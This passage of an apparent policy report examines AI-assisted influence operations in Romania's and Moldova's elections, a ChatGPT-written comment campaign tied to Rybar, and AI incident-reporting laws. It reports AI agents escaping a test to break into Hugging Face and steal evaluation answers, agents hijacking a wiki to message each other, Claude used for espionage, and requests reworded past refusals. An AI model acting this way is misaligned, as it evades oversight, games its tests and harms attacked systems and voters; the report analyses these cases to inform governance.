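As part of the campaign, more than 100 influencers posted videos describing an ideal president without naming anyone, and other accounts named Georgescu in the comments. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money for these videos to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. The party said that someone had hijacked its campaign. If so, the hijackers could still have been Russian, but the payments to the influencers are not evidence that they were.

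VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that exposed the Pravda network, also described the artificial promotion of content on TikTok and the manipulation of influencers. Ernst notes in *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections* that companies with ties to Ukraine had paid some of the influencers. Either a Russian or a Romanian client could have hired such companies.

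In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general said that Russia had waged a hybrid campaign that benefited Georgescu, and announced charges against him. Prosecutors allege that after the annulment Georgescu and Horațiu Potra, who leads a group of mercenaries, discussed using people with military training to turn protests in Bucharest violent. The charges do not concern TikTok, so a conviction would not show who had promoted Georgescu online. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) gives the date of the first hearing as 9 September 2026.

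TikTok's own statements seem to conflict. According to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, TikTok told Romania and the Commission that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of the alleged network of 25,000 accounts. SpotMedia's *Romania Not the Focus of US Judiciary Committee Report* points out that TikTok had also reported removing accounts, including a network of about 27,000 in December 2024 that had promoted Georgescu and the far-right party AUR. The statements could both be accurate if the accounts belonged to a business that sells fake likes and followers to anyone, since finding such a business does not identify its customer or tie it to a candidate's campaign.

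The first statement became public in *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), an interim staff report from the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee, which had subpoenaed ten technology companies. The report used TikTok's denial to question the annulment and accused the Commission itself of interfering in European elections. The documents are useful evidence of what TikTok told officials, but they cannot rule out Russian involvement, because TikTok was defending its own conduct and could see only its own platform. According to Năstase's *Nicusor Dan* (2026), Romania's current president, Nicușor Dan, objected that the passages on Romania only partly reflected the response of "a single private company".

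Dan has promised a report on the annulment and on Russian influence but had not released it by September 2026, according to Ionescu (2026) in *Nicușor Dan spune de ce nu a publicat încă raportul*. Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026) noted that there was still no report on 6 December, two years after the ruling. A week earlier, Dan had attributed the annulment to opaque campaign financing and promotion and the abuse of social networks, not to Russian influence, according to Nitu (2026) in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*.

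Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election because of breaches of Romanian election law, and its ruling did not depend on who was behind them. News reports and research papers often describe the ruling as a finding of foreign interference, so the public has been arguing about who was responsible, which the court did not need to decide.

The court said in its ruling that the campaign had used digital technologies and artificial intelligence without transparency, but it did not identify any AI-generated video or AI-run account. The public evidence is about paid influencers, copied comments and fake accounts, none of which requires generative AI. TikTok's recommendation algorithm is an AI system, and the campaign evidently tried to exploit it, but people who buy likes also do this. On this evidence, generative AI played a small part in Romania's election, and possibly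 none.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections. The European Commission suspects that TikTok did neither properly. The Diplomat's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024) lists the evidence the Commission had at the start: the declassified Romanian files, third-party reports, TikTok's risk assessments for 2023 and 2024, and its internal documents. The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to prepare for manipulation from any source, but does not have to prove that Russia was involved.

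Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, saw enforcement working at two speeds, slow when analysing risks and setting standards, and fast and politically charged in crises. The crisis enforcement worked reasonably well. According to European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts*, the order to preserve data covered national elections from 24 November 2024 to 31 March 2025, so TikTok could not lawfully delete the relevant records while officials decided what to do. But the period it covered ended before Romania reran its election in May 2025.

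The European Commission's investigation of TikTok has produced no decision. In January 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen confirmed that it was still open, and Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) quotes a Romanian member of the European Parliament asking for "rapid response mechanisms, not post-factum findings". In February a Commission spokesman called TikTok "extremely cooperative". In October he said that the Commission was still requesting a large amount of information, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). The Commission could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

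In November 2026, the European Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok in a different matter. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns feeds that keep showing people videos about subjects such as sadness or body image.

Manipulation continued in the meantime. In the five weeks before the rerun, Democracy Reporting International counted 323 TikTok accounts that impersonated candidates or parties, as reported in *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy*. This count cannot be compared directly with the figure of 25,000, because the two measure different things and one research group can find far fewer accounts than TikTok could.

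### Moldova before its 2025 vote

Moldova voted on 28 September 2025. Its authorities had a year's more experience than Romania's, because police had uncovered a large vote-buying scheme around the 2024 presidential election, which they linked to Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman living in Moscow. Investigators outside the government were also looking for interference before the vote.

| What they found | Who found it | When it became public |
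|---|---|---|
| Fake news videos that imitated Western media and attacked Moldova's government | NewsGuard and other research groups | Summer 2025 |
| A network that paid Moldovans to post pro-Russian content on TikTok and Facebook | A BBC reporter who joined it under cover | 21 September |
| An alleged plan for riots, with training in Serbia | Moldovan police and prosecutors | 22 September |
| REST Media's connection to Rybar | DFRLab | 23 September |
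| Comments promoting a REST article, written with ChatGPT | OpenAI | February 2026 |

The network that the BBC reported on is the clearest case of AI use before the vote. Its organizers offered recruits about $170 a month and told them to write posts with ChatGPT, but warned them not to use AI too much in case the posts looked artificial. The recruits supplied the accounts, so the network did not have to create fake identities that a platform might detect.

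### REST Media and Rybar

Five days before the election, DFRLab publicly linked REST Media to Rybar, a Russian network that is under EU sanctions and whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. REST had appeared a few months before the election and presented itself as an independent news outlet. DFRLab found the link through technical traces that REST's operators had left on their website and in its image files.

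OpenAI later found a different part of the same operation. In August 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar pasted in a REST article that accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova, and asked for a set of comments about it. Three Telegram channels, none openly connected to Rybar, each posted one of the comments with a link to the article. To readers who followed all three, these would have looked like independent recommendations.

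In another batch, four Telegram accounts posted the comments and two of them quoted the other two, so one user's output looked like a conversation. OpenAI could not establish how the text got from ChatGPT to these accounts, which also posted material its models had not written. The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, such as running social media accounts and placing paid articles. Other prompts outlined campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. These documents suggest Rybar was trying to sell influence as a service, though OpenAI found no sign in Africa that the plans there had gone ahead.

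The seven tweets mentioned earlier are the best evidence of what gave Rybar's posts their reach, though OpenAI does not connect them to Moldova. OpenAI found six of them on X, and the table compares the least and most viewed of those six.

| Account | Followers | Views | Followers per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-viewed tweet | 827 | 57 | About 15 |
| Most-viewed tweet | Over 600,000 | Over 150,000 | About 4 |

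The figures support OpenAI's view that followers mattered more than AI authorship, but the larger account got about 2,600 times as many views with only about 700 times as many followers. Its followers may have been more active, X may have recommended the tweet more widely, or the wording may have been better. Six tweets are too few to separate these explanations. But if an operator already controls an account with 600,000 followers, a language model mainly saves time writing its posts.

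OpenAI rated the operation at the top of Category Three on the Breakout Scale because its content had spread widely on social media but no mainstream outlet had picked it up.

### Where the evidence arrived late

Before the vote, Romanian authorities and TikTok had a channel that could deal with individual videos. Officials had contacted TikTok about videos that lacked the identifiers Romanian law requires on campaign material, and TikTok says it acted within 24 hours, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). But the two sides apparently failed to exchange evidence about the network as a whole. TikTok's claim that nobody had shown it evidence of 25,000 accounts suggests that Romania never gave it a usable list. TikTok could have looked for links between the accounts itself, but it removed the network of about 27,000 accounts only in December, after the vote.

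A Romanian political scientist in Dublin told Ungureanu (2026), in *INTERVIU. „Ce am văzut la anularea alegerilor a fost disperarea instituțiilor statului*, that the public still does not know what Romania's own agencies had learned about Georgescu's campaign before people voted. Either the agencies knew and warned nobody in time, or they, like TikTok, failed to notice the 25,000 accounts.

The Commission received Romania's classified documents only after the first round and then needed time to assess them. Albert reports that 21 Romanian civil-society groups wrote a letter faulting TikTok, the Commission and the national regulator.

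Information moved faster in Moldova, partly because much of it did not have to pass through a government. The BBC and DFRLab published directly, and DFRLab also analysed the BBC's data. The gap in information sharing was between OpenAI and everyone else. OpenAI published its account of the REST comments almost five months after the election, and cited DFRLab's article as the source for the connection between REST and Rybar. The prompt dates from August, so earlier detection and a private warning could in principle have given DFRLab a lead, or Moldova's authorities time to investigate. OpenAI did not disclose in its account when it discovered the user or whether it told anyone before publishing.

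Moldova's earlier exposure may have helped, but the two results cannot prove it. Moldova's governing party won just over 50% of the vote and might have won anyway, and the two elections were for different kinds of office.

### The EU and G7 warning systems

The EU's Rapid Alert System, created in March 2019 and run by the EU's diplomatic service, is a private platform where contact points in the member states and EU institutions share reports of foreign manipulation. If Romania posts a description of a suspicious network, for example, Poland can check whether the same accounts are active there, and governments can agree on a joint response. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors found that members used the system to share information, but that it had not yet issued an alert and did not include online platforms.

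Fact-checkers and civil-society groups can flag urgent cases to participating platforms around an election through a separate arrangement under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation. Each platform then decides what to do under its own rules.

The G7 created its Rapid Response Mechanism at its 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada. Each member and the EU has a contact point, and a unit in Canada's foreign ministry coordinates them. That unit also monitors public social media for foreign campaigns, and in 2023 it exposed a Spamouflage campaign against Canadian members of parliament.

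Both systems can pass on warnings but can't compel anyone to act. A government must first notice suspicious activity, decide that it is foreign and be willing to share it, perhaps without revealing how it knows. Romania's experience suggests that noticing the activity and deciding that it is foreign are the hard steps. Countries also need to describe what they see in the same way. In the collection introduced by Feldstein, Unver says the shared Western framework has made early detection and data collection more systematic. The obstacles he lists include differences in the threats countries face and in how platforms are built, so a method that works on X may fail on TikTok.

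Because Moldova is not in the EU, the Digital Services Act does not protect its voters, and the Commission could not have opened a case on their behalf like the one it opened over Romania's election. Instead, the EU sent a team of specialists in hybrid threats before the vote, in addition to a civilian mission that had been there since 2023. Such help depends on the EU's goodwill, whereas a member state can at least demand that the Commission apply the law.

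### The US units closed in 2025

The United States used to contribute many of the warnings. In June 2024 it joined Britain and Canada in publicly exposing what they called a Russian plot to influence Moldova's presidential election. That October, a fake video showed someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania, and US intelligence and law enforcement agencies attributed it to Russia within about a day. The video came from Storm-1516, the campaign that made up the story about Zelenskyy owning a yacht. Within the next year, most of the US units that exposed and attributed such operations lost their staff or ceased to be separate units.

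| Unit | What it did | What happened | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert campaigns and passed tips to platforms | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it on 5 February 2025 | No dedicated unit, though other FBI agents can still open cases |
| Election staff at CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Helped local officials with security and false claims about voting | The agency put staff on leave in February and cut funding for an information-sharing centre | States and private groups took on some of the work |
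| State Department's counter-manipulation office | Exposed foreign campaigns and worked with allies | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it on 16 April | No direct successor |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordinated the intelligence agencies' assessments | Intelligence chief Tulsi Gabbard announced in August that she would wind it down | Other parts of her office were to absorb its core functions |

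The State Department office had replaced the Global Engagement Center, which closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate. In September 2025, three weeks before Moldova voted, the Financial Times reported that the department was also ending agreements with European governments on countering foreign manipulation.

Supporters of the closures said the units had overstepped their role by policing Americans' speech. Rubio accused the State Department office and its predecessor of spending more than $50 million a year and helping to silence Americans. For instance, the predecessor had given a grant to the Global Disinformation Index, which rated several conservative US outlets as high-risk. Bondi wanted to free resources for more pressing work and prevent "weaponization". Gabbard called the intelligence centre redundant.

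These complaints had some basis. An agency that reports a suspected foreign account to a platform can easily be wrong about who runs it, and a company may find it hard to refuse a request from the government that regulates it. But in 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected the main lawsuit over such contacts because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused the moderation they complained of. The court did not decide whether the contacts were lawful.

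Critics replied that the closures removed people who could recognize a foreign campaign, as well as those accused of censorship. Emerson Brooking of DFRLab argued that the Foreign Malign Influence Center existed to solve redundancy, since many agencies each hold part of the evidence. James Rubin, who had led the Global Engagement Center, described the end of the European agreements as unilateral disarmament.

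Some of the capacity survived, since US officials were among those who described the four agent-run campaigns of 2026. But foreign governments and platforms seem to have lost a predictable way to receive warnings. Nobody has shown that the closures caused Moldova to miss a particular piece of evidence, though a missing warning would leave little trace.

### When the response damages trust

Annulling an election cancels every vote, including those of people who were not deceived. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, said that a court should annul an election only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely solely on classified intelligence to do so. It also said that the ruling should set out the violations and the evidence precisely. Romania had published some of its intelligence, but not enough for outsiders to test the central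 claims.

Other explanations have since filled the gap. In November 2026 AUR published its own report. According to Cristescu (2026), in *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor*, the party argues that the accusation of Russian interference gave several groups with different interests a common language. AUR gains from that argument, but the government has published no full account that voters could compare with it. Veridica's *FAKE NEWS* traces how websites known for pro-Russian stories presented the US House report as proof that Georgescu was the rightful president. Propagandists no longer had to invent a story about a stolen election because they could twist an official US document to support it.

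Romanian prosecutors also opened a criminal file on the annulment in July 2026 after receiving 600 complaints (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*). The senator Victoria Stoiciu warned that the unexplained annulment breeds apathy, but turnout has not fallen so far. It was about 53% in the annulled round, slightly higher in the first round of the rerun, and 65% in the runoff that Dan won.

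The annulment did not shrink the far-right vote either. Romania barred Georgescu from the rerun, but AUR's leader, George Simion, won 41% in its first round, compared with the 37% that he and Georgescu had won together in November. Anger at the annulment or the economy may have added to Simion's support, but these totals don't show which.

Moldova avoided an annulment, but its electoral commission also risked damaging trust in the election, to a lesser degree, when it excluded two pro-Russian parties two days before the vote. It cited illegal financing among other grounds. International observers criticized the timing because it left the parties almost no chance to appeal. The authorities may have been right about the financing, but acting so late gave the parties' supporters a reason to doubt the result.

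## Reporting AI incidents across borders

OpenAI published its evidence on Moldova's election almost five months after the vote, and no law clearly required it to tell anyone sooner. The EU, California, New York and China require companies to report certain incidents to a government. An AI incident usually means an event in which an AI system's operation, failure or misuse causes harm, but the legal definitions are narrower. Lawmakers wrote them mainly to cover deaths, cyberattacks and models that escape human control, so influence operations rarely qualify.

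### Who must report what

Article 55 sets out one of the two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act. It applies to companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), counts an incident as serious if it leads, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

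The Act does not define "undue delay". The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report, counted from when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company then updates its report every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it binds nobody yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments in July postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most systems and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Article 55 is therefore the duty that matters in late 2026. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect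 AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold for reporting. A "critical safety incident" involves death or injury from stolen model files or loss of control of a model, harm from a "catastrophic risk", or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarizes catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and that involves help with weapons of mass destruction, crime by an AI acting autonomously, or loss of control. New York's RAISE Act uses some of these definitions but requires reports within 72 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes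 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

China's reporting measures concern cybersecurity in general. They apply to both Chinese and foreign network operators in China, and one threshold is a leak of more than a million people's data, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). The deadlines come from ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025).

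| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 and code | Suppliers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Under the code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In force |
| EU, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Authority of the country where the incident occurred, or the AI Office if one company made both model and system | 2, 10 or 15 days | No practical effect until December 2027 |
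| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours to an authority such as the police if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| China, incident-reporting measures | Network operators | The authority responsible for the operator | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for others | In force since November 2025 |

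Summaries of SB 53 differ on who must report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) mentions only large developers, while the California State Assembly's analysis applies the requirement to any frontier developer, as the law itself does.

### An espionage campaign and a set of fake accounts

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it closed accounts and alerted victims and authorities. The agent-run campaigns of 2026 are the other test case. Their operators used downloaded Chinese models to run fake accounts.

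| Rule | Espionage using Claude | Agent-run accounts |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 and code | Probably reportable within five days | Only if a campaign led to a listed harm, such as a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| EU, Article 73 | No | No, though a similar system aimed at an EU vote could count from December 2027 |
| California | No: the law was not yet in force, and no known harm reached its threshold | No |
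| New York | No, for the same reasons | No |
| China | No: the known targets were not networks in China | No: the known targets were users abroad |

The espionage case fits the EU code well because the code explicitly mentions cyberattacks. The Act does not mention them, so a company that had not signed the code could argue that stolen files alone are not serious harm. It is also unclear whether a breach with no victim in the EU would count. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether the authorities it told included the AI Office.

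The victims may also have had to report the incident. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that European data-protection law treats a breach of personal data the same way whether or not a human carried it out. A European company that lost such data would normally have had 72 hours to notify its regulator. Victims of an influence operation seldom have a comparable duty, because someone who reads a fake post has lost no data.

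The EU code lists "harmful manipulation" of large populations as one of the four systemic risks that companies must assess, and it mentions the threat to democratic processes. But deceiving an electorate is not among the events that companies must report. A company may therefore have to assess this risk before it releases a model, yet have no duty to report it when a propagandist uses the model in an influence operation.

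Influence operations may be reportable as breaches of fundamental-rights law, but only in narrow circumstances. If an operator used Claude to profile French voters as the Istanbul company profiled Malaysian ones, and had no legal basis for collecting their data, the breach of data-protection law could make the incident reportable. An operation that posed as Americans complaining about electricity bills would probably not qualify, even if its cartoons reached millions of people.

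China's measures come closest to using reach to decide which incidents must be reported. Daily Security Review's *China Tightens Cyber Rules, Forcing One-Hour Reporting for Major Incidents* reports that their thresholds include how widely online content has spread, which is similar to what the Breakout Scale considers. The measures presumably target content that the authorities prohibit, whether true or false. A foreign campaign on a Chinese network might therefore be reportable, but the police campaign against Sanae Takaichi on X would not be.

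### Who would report an open-weight campaign

The maker of the model is the obvious candidate. The AI Act exempts open-weight models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The AI Office would have to designate such a model individually before Article 55 applied to it. Newer models may well exceed the threshold.

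A company with a duty to report still cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded. The code therefore has companies follow police and media reports, social media and incident databases. A Chinese developer could in principle learn about the agent campaigns from The New York Times and then file a report in Brussels, but no Chinese developer was among the code's first signatories.

The operators of an influence campaign could also become responsible for reporting. From December 2027, the EU will class AI systems intended to sway voters as high-risk, except for back-office campaign tools. Someone who built a set of AI agents to influence an EU election might count as the provider of such a system and would then have to report it, though nobody running a covert campaign will do so.

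Social media companies are much better placed to notice the accounts, but these laws put the duty on the AI's supplier, not the service where its output appears. California and New York will also take reports from the public, and the EU code asks companies to tell outsiders how to reach the AI Office, so a researcher who found an agent-run network could alert a regulator. In the two states, though, the harm would almost certainly fall below the threshold.

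### Reports filed so far

The EU's rule has had some use, though no publicly known report concerns an influence operation. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, the models were trying to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office. They consider this incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

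The companies' other disclosures have been uneven. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Commission later confirmed that it had a report but would not give the date, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met any deadline. In the RubyGems incident, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but had filed no formal report when Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* appeared. Euractiv adds that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

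Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers such events. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing "in real world conditions". MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a test and attacks real systems. Despite this uncertainty, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model suppliers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

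California's system is harder to judge from outside because, according to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and even the versions lawmakers see may omit trade secrets. The state will publish its first summary in 2027.

### The OECD's common format

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has tried to make reports from different countries comparable. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 pieces of information for incident reports. The framework is voluntary, but reports that follow it must include seven of the 29, such as what happened, when, and what kind of harm resulted. Its definition of an incident is broader than the EU's because it includes harm to communities, which could cover an influence campaign that set neighbours against each other.

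None of the laws in the table requires a company to use the OECD's form, although the European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance on Article 73 that EU reporting seeks to align with the OECD framework "wherever possible". California and New York require only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. A California report with only these items would not contain enough information to complete an OECD record. The EU code lists nine items, including a root-cause analysis.

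The OECD's incident monitor is used more, but it gathers news articles automatically and does not collect reports from companies. Investigators can use it to find press coverage of influence operations, but they should not treat its entries as verified incidents. One summary, for example, overstated a Russian contractor's plans for chatbots.

### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most take part through a government body that tests AI models. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that describes its work more accurately.

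By July 2025 the network had completed three rounds of joint testing, in which institutes put the same model through the same tasks and compare methods. The third round tested AI agents in several languages, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. This work could help members agree on what counts as a dangerous agent, and it has given technical staff in different governments a reason to know one another.

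The network is not an emergency service, as it has not announced a 24-hour contact point or any requirement to share information about incidents. Its members test models rather than investigate fake accounts. Investigators traced the agent campaigns of 2026 to China, Iran and Israel, none of which was a founding member of the network.

### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to US restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials have discussed AI since, but neither government appears to have announced a hotline for AI emergencies.

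Older channels between the United States and China have a discouraging record. A telephone link between the two defence ministries dates from 2008, and a 2015 agreement on cybercrime included a hotline. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The cybercrime dialogue apparently lapsed after 2017.

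The Hugging Face break-in is the best argument for a new hotline. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI revealed five days later that its own agents were responsible. According to HSF Kramer, OpenAI learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's disclosure. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing could have spent those five days believing that the United States had carried out the attack. A call would have helped only once OpenAI knew what its agents had done, so a hotline also depends on companies monitoring their own systems.

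### Shared formats, hotlines and exercises

A shared report format would take less effort than the other proposals for international response. If every report gave the date, the model, the harm and the countries affected, governments could tell whether they were describing the same event. Reports on influence operations should also have space for account names, web addresses and hashtags. OpenAI found the accounts attacking Takaichi through one unusual hashtag, and an explanation of why ChatGPT had produced a particular sentence would have been little help.

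But a common format does not help if the recipient is not allowed to share the report. California's law lets officials send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. The EU may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only if the two sides have an agreement that protects it. Within the EU, once the high-risk rules apply, a company that makes both a model and the system built on it will report to the AI Office. The Office must then forward the information to the country where the company or its representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

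Hotlines would be faster, and the EU and G7 election warning systems already provide something similar among allies. Canada has proposed a more permanent body, a Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups asked EU leaders to support it. Judging by its name, the board seems to be modeled on the Financial Stability Board, where finance officials coordinate their response to risks. Such a board could agree on definitions and contacts, but as with hotlines, it would be difficult to get rivals to respond.

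Joint exercises have a modest record. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held what it described as the first government exercise on an AI security incident, with technology companies and foreign partners. It used the results in a 2025 guide to voluntary information-sharing. Exercises suit influence operations because participants can invent the evidence instead of revealing a real investigation. A rehearsal of the *Leeds Ledger* case would show within an afternoon that the British police cannot get the Chinese payment record.

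One objection to mandatory reporting is that it could expose companies to liability. Tim Laseter of the University of Virginia, quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), warns that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary disclosure and leave everyone less informed. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts that this will hold in practice. The AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic and can also recommend fines, which will not reassure cautious company lawyers.

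Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A similar system for AI could take reports on influence operations that fall below the legal threshold for mandatory reporting. Companies now publish such reports when it suits them or not at all.

Keeping incident reports confidential makes companies more candid but leaves outsiders with little to check. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what consequences California's reports will have. The lack of public information is a serious problem for investigating influence operations, because much of the evidence has come from journalists and academics who compared different investigators' findings. Regulators could release account names and web addresses after a short delay while keeping trade secrets and users' data confidential.

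The most serious objection is that adversaries can learn from the reports. The EU code requires companies to describe how someone got past a model's safeguards, including the inputs used. A leaked report on the Central African radio station could show other operators how to reword requests that Claude had refused. Governments can reduce this danger by sharing the suspicious activity they observe and leaving out the methods. A warning that 40 new accounts are using a certain hashtag lets a partner start searching without learning how the sender detected the accounts.

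That precaution fails if the partner is behind the operation. If the United States had warned Beijing about the Takaichi accounts, the Chinese police would have learned which ones to abandon. Warning Beijing that an experimental agent had escaped and was attacking a Chinese hospital would reveal far less and might prevent a crisis. A US–China line should therefore cover accidents first, and governments should share evidence on influence operations only with countries that are not running them.
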